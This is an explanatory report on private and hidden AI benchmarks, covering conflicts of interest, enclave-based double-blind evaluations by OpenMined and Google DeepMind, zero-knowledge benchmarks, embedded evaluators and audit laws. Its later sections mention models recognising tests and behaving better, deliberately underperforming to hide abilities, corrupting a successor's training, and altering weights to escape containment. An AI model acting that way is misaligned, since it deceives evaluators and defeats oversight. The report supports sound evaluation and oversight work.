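Some of the companies that run hidden tests also sell training data to the developers they grade. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its SEAL leaderboards. Such a company has a reason to write tests that suit its clients. Even without intending to cheat, its staff may prefer answers like those they wrote as training data. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in SEAL's rankings.

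The researchers simulated the innocent version with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' human experts. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models' replies to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the one trained on its answers 60.9% of the time.

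Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals. The judges disagreed in the direction one would expect if each favoured its own style. The experiment can't show how much each judge contributed to the gap, because nobody knows which model was really better. The result applies only to tests where somebody judges the quality of an answer. A fixed answer key leaves less room for a judge's preferences, although the owner still chooses the questions.

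To limit conflicts of interest, Bansal and Maini recommend that evaluators declare their financial ties to developers and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. The enclave and EzPC do not address these conflicts, because they would run a biased test just as securely.

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a test's content should be hidden and its design published. They use the SAT, the American college admissions exam, as their example. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outsiders can judge what the exam measures without reading it. The US standards agency NIST similarly tests companies' face recognition software on images the companies never see, and publishes its methods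 and results. NIST also sells nothing to the companies it tests.

A student who takes the SAT may remember a few questions, but a company that receives a test through its API can record all of it, so Truong and colleagues want owners to keep replacing questions and to limit how often each one is used. They also want to hide the scoring rule, because developers can tailor a model to a rule they know. Hiding the rule conflicts with the enclave arrangement, where the model owner and the dataset owner both need to inspect the evaluation program. A model owner that can't see how the program marks answers has to trust the dataset owner on the marking too. For most tests it seems better to publish the scoring rule and hide only the questions and labels.

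*P4Bench*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, publishes its problems and hides only the answers. The model's owner submits a zero-knowledge proof that the model's answer is correct. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer, so nobody has to trust the test's owner to mark fairly. The method needs problems whose answers a short program can check, which rules out essays, medical advice and most other uses of a language model. *P4Bench* uses two kinds of problem. In Boolean satisfiability, the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. In the discrete logarithm problem, the task is to find an unknown exponent, such as the power of 3 that leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7 (the third, since 27 = 3 × 7 + 6).

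The proof shows that the company has a correct answer, but not that its model found it. Ordinary software can solve small problems of both kinds, so the company could run a solver, or ask a mathematician, and submit a valid proof. It could also train its next model on the solutions, which would bring contamination back. To rule this out, the company would also have to prove that a particular set of committed weights produced the answer, as in *zkGPT*, or run the model in an enclave that feeds it the problems directly.

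## What has private benchmarking done for third-party assessment so far?

In third-party assessment, someone other than a model's developer tests or audits the model. Private benchmarking's main contributions so far are two small trials with enclaves, one in 2024 on public material and one in 2026 on a Google model. Only the second trial involved real secrets on both sides.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they mainly wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on what to run.

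Each organisation put its material on its own server, and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code using only the mock versions. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and OpenMined's PySyft software sent the real model and questions to an Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

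The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The other 96% went on preparing the evaluation and getting it approved, though it involved only five questions and GPT-2, a model anyone can download. Reviewers with real secrets at stake would have had more to worry about. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which the owner of a closed model would want to hide. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect their actual confidential material.

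### The 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind announced the second trial in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). "Double-blind" here means the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the questions. The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), builds on the 2024 trial. It doesn't cite TRUCE, but the idea is the same as TRUCE's enclave arrangement.

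Two outside bodies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, low-cost model from an earlier generation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that studies how to audit leading AI developers, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

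For the AVERI test, the model ran on one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory in Google's cloud, inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's enclave technology. Google loaded the uncompressed weights, so the test avoided the gap between compressed and full models that affected the *Attestable Audits* prototype. But Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that these were the weights Google's customers use.

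Their general procedure has seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software and check it.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the prompts.
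5. Each uploads its private files and code to the enclave, blacking out any code it wants to keep secret.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

Step 6 is difficult because an evaluator who can't read the model owner's code can't tell whether it will copy the prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues point out that even a secret program consists of ordinary small operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. Open-source libraries like PyTorch supply these operations, and anyone can check which of them send data over a network. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out lines use only operations from an approved list. The evaluator then knows that these lines do only local arithmetic, without knowing which operations they use or in what order.

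The evaluator can redact parts of its own code in the same way. Its approved list has to be stricter, because the evaluator receives the results and hidden code could otherwise leak the model's weights through them.

The pilot released the model's responses, not just a score. AVERI decrypted them, and its staff judged them. AILuminate normally uses other AI models to judge responses, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Because people did the judging, no second model had to run inside the enclave, but the results are hard to compare with ordinary AILuminate ratings.

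### How well did it protect the questions?

The pilot departed from its own design in several places, and each departure required the evaluators to put more trust in Google.

| | Design | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden model code | Uses only approved open-source operations | Included some of Google's proprietary code, which AVERI could not fully inspect or check against a list |
| System software | Anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same fingerprint | The source is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the builds because they require private signing keys |
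| Attestation | Each party verifies it without relying on a central service | Google's services sign and verify it |
| Cloud provider | Does not collude with the chip maker | Also owns the model |

Trask and colleagues disclose the first three departures. They judged that replacing Google's proprietary code with open-source parts would take too much engineering for this project, and they told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. They also note that an outside body has validated the process that builds the system software. Google's announcement mentions none of this and simply says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

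The last row of the table matters most because the design assumes that only the cloud provider and the chip maker working together could break the enclave. Here the cloud provider was also the company under test, and recent physical attacks on enclaves suggest the provider might not need the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if a chip's secret keys leak, but they don't discuss these attacks.

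The pilot probably protected the prompts well against accidental exposure, because they never passed in readable form through the systems that handle ordinary API queries. It also made deliberate access harder, but couldn't rule it out. Google would have had to hide something in its unreviewed code or tamper with its own cloud, and either would be a serious fraud that several employees might know about.

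Using another company's cloud would remove the conflict of interest, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's machines, which it may like even less.

Trask and colleagues don't report the pilot's scores, number of prompts or running time. Without scores, the pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but not how safe the model is. A comparison between the reserve prompts and AILuminate's public ones would have been especially useful, because a much better result on the public prompts would have suggested contamination. They put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from an Nvidia blog post, not from the pilot. They also give the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

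The test was also not double-blind in the usual sense. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real treatment. AVERI's staff knew they were judging a Google model, which could have influenced their verdicts on borderline answers. They could have reduced this risk by mixing in unlabelled answers from other models.

The people who took part in the pilot also wrote the account of it. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its first author lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined acknowledges that Google was among the early funders of PySyft. AVERI has a stake too, since it wants outside auditing to become normal practice. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage presents the institute as the culmination of 14 years of thinking about AI policy.

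### What would it take to do this routinely?

Trask and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware speed. The 2024 timings support this for a tiny test. The 2026 report doesn't give the hours that lawyers and engineers spent, so it's hard to say whether the process now takes less of their time. The researchers want to automate most of the checking and reduce it to a simple sign, like the padlock browsers show for secure websites.

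Larger models need more than one chip. The next step in their plan is to connect many machines with H100 or newer B200 chips over encrypted links and to hide more of the model's architecture. The 2024 team warned that such clusters create a new risk because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model works.

They also speculate that attestation could help contain a dangerous model during a cybersecurity test. If the model altered its weights or its test environment, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the procedure they describe fingerprints each layer of software only as it loads, so the system would have to keep repeating the measurement to catch later changes.

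### Which assessments suit a hidden test?

Hidden tests are most useful where the questions themselves are secret or dangerous. A set of prompts about nuclear weapons might help a malicious reader, and a government may have classified the facts needed to mark the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside testers particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or the expertise. Isaac and colleagues likewise suggest using the double-blind method for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

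Security is also a reason to protect the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes growing concern that stolen weights could threaten national security or help people misuse a model. A government tester may therefore prefer not to hold a copy that it would have to guard.

Some evaluators use simpler arrangements. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models in a closed-off environment on data their developers haven't seen. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's role is much like that of the trusted third party in TRUCE. In medicine, where patient records need to stay private, MLCommons' MedPerf platform sends models to the hospitals that hold the data.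 It has also run encrypted medical imaging models in an enclave on Google's cloud.

All these tests measure only a model's answers. A model may have a dangerous ability that it doesn't show when asked, or retain hazardous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave in which evaluators could study the model's internal calculations through a standard interface. The interface would provide useful measurements without revealing the weights, and a filter would limit how much information could leave. Without that limit, an evaluator might collect enough detailed measurements to reconstruct parts of the model.

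### What can embedded evaluators see that a hidden test can't?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this is necessary because much of the risk depends on how a company uses and controls its models internally. It recommends that evaluators first examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. A company could pass every hidden benchmark and still be weak in all three areas.

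Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside tests have usually taken place shortly before a model's public release, though the company may have been using the model internally long before then. A misaligned model could do damage during that period, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also wants outsiders to assess the training run itself, including earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs. A benchmark could test those earlier versions too, but its results wouldn't show how the model came to behave as it does.

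Anthropic was among the first companies to act on the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members work on company hardware and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

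OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research (2026) warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

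Embedded evaluation depends on personal trust much more than an enclave does. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The public then has to believe the evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for several organisations to be embedded in each company, free to say where they disagree.

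Embedded evaluators and enclaves can complement each other. An evaluator who runs a secret test on the company's own computers may expose the questions, and an enclave would help protect them. The evaluator could check things that the 2026 pilot did not verify, such as whether the weights in the enclave match those that customers use.

### Does hiding the questions stop a model from recognising a test?

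A model can recognise a test without having seen the questions. For instance, a request for bomb-making instructions with no context looks more like a safety test than a typical user's request. If the model behaves better on prompts that look like tests, its score will be misleading however well the evaluator has protected the questions. Apollo Research lists this awareness of being tested as one of the main limits of testing only the finished model.

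A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most for tests of behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a harmful request. In a mathematics test, a model that recognises the test still has to solve the problem, although it could deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Evaluators can make their prompts more realistic, and embedded evaluators may be able to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use.

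### Do audit laws require hidden tests?

Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit can cover a company's records and safety procedures without any hidden test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. None of those duties involves testing a model on questions its developer can't see. For now, companies agree to private benchmarks mainly by choice, and they can turn down an evaluator whose questions they would rather not face.
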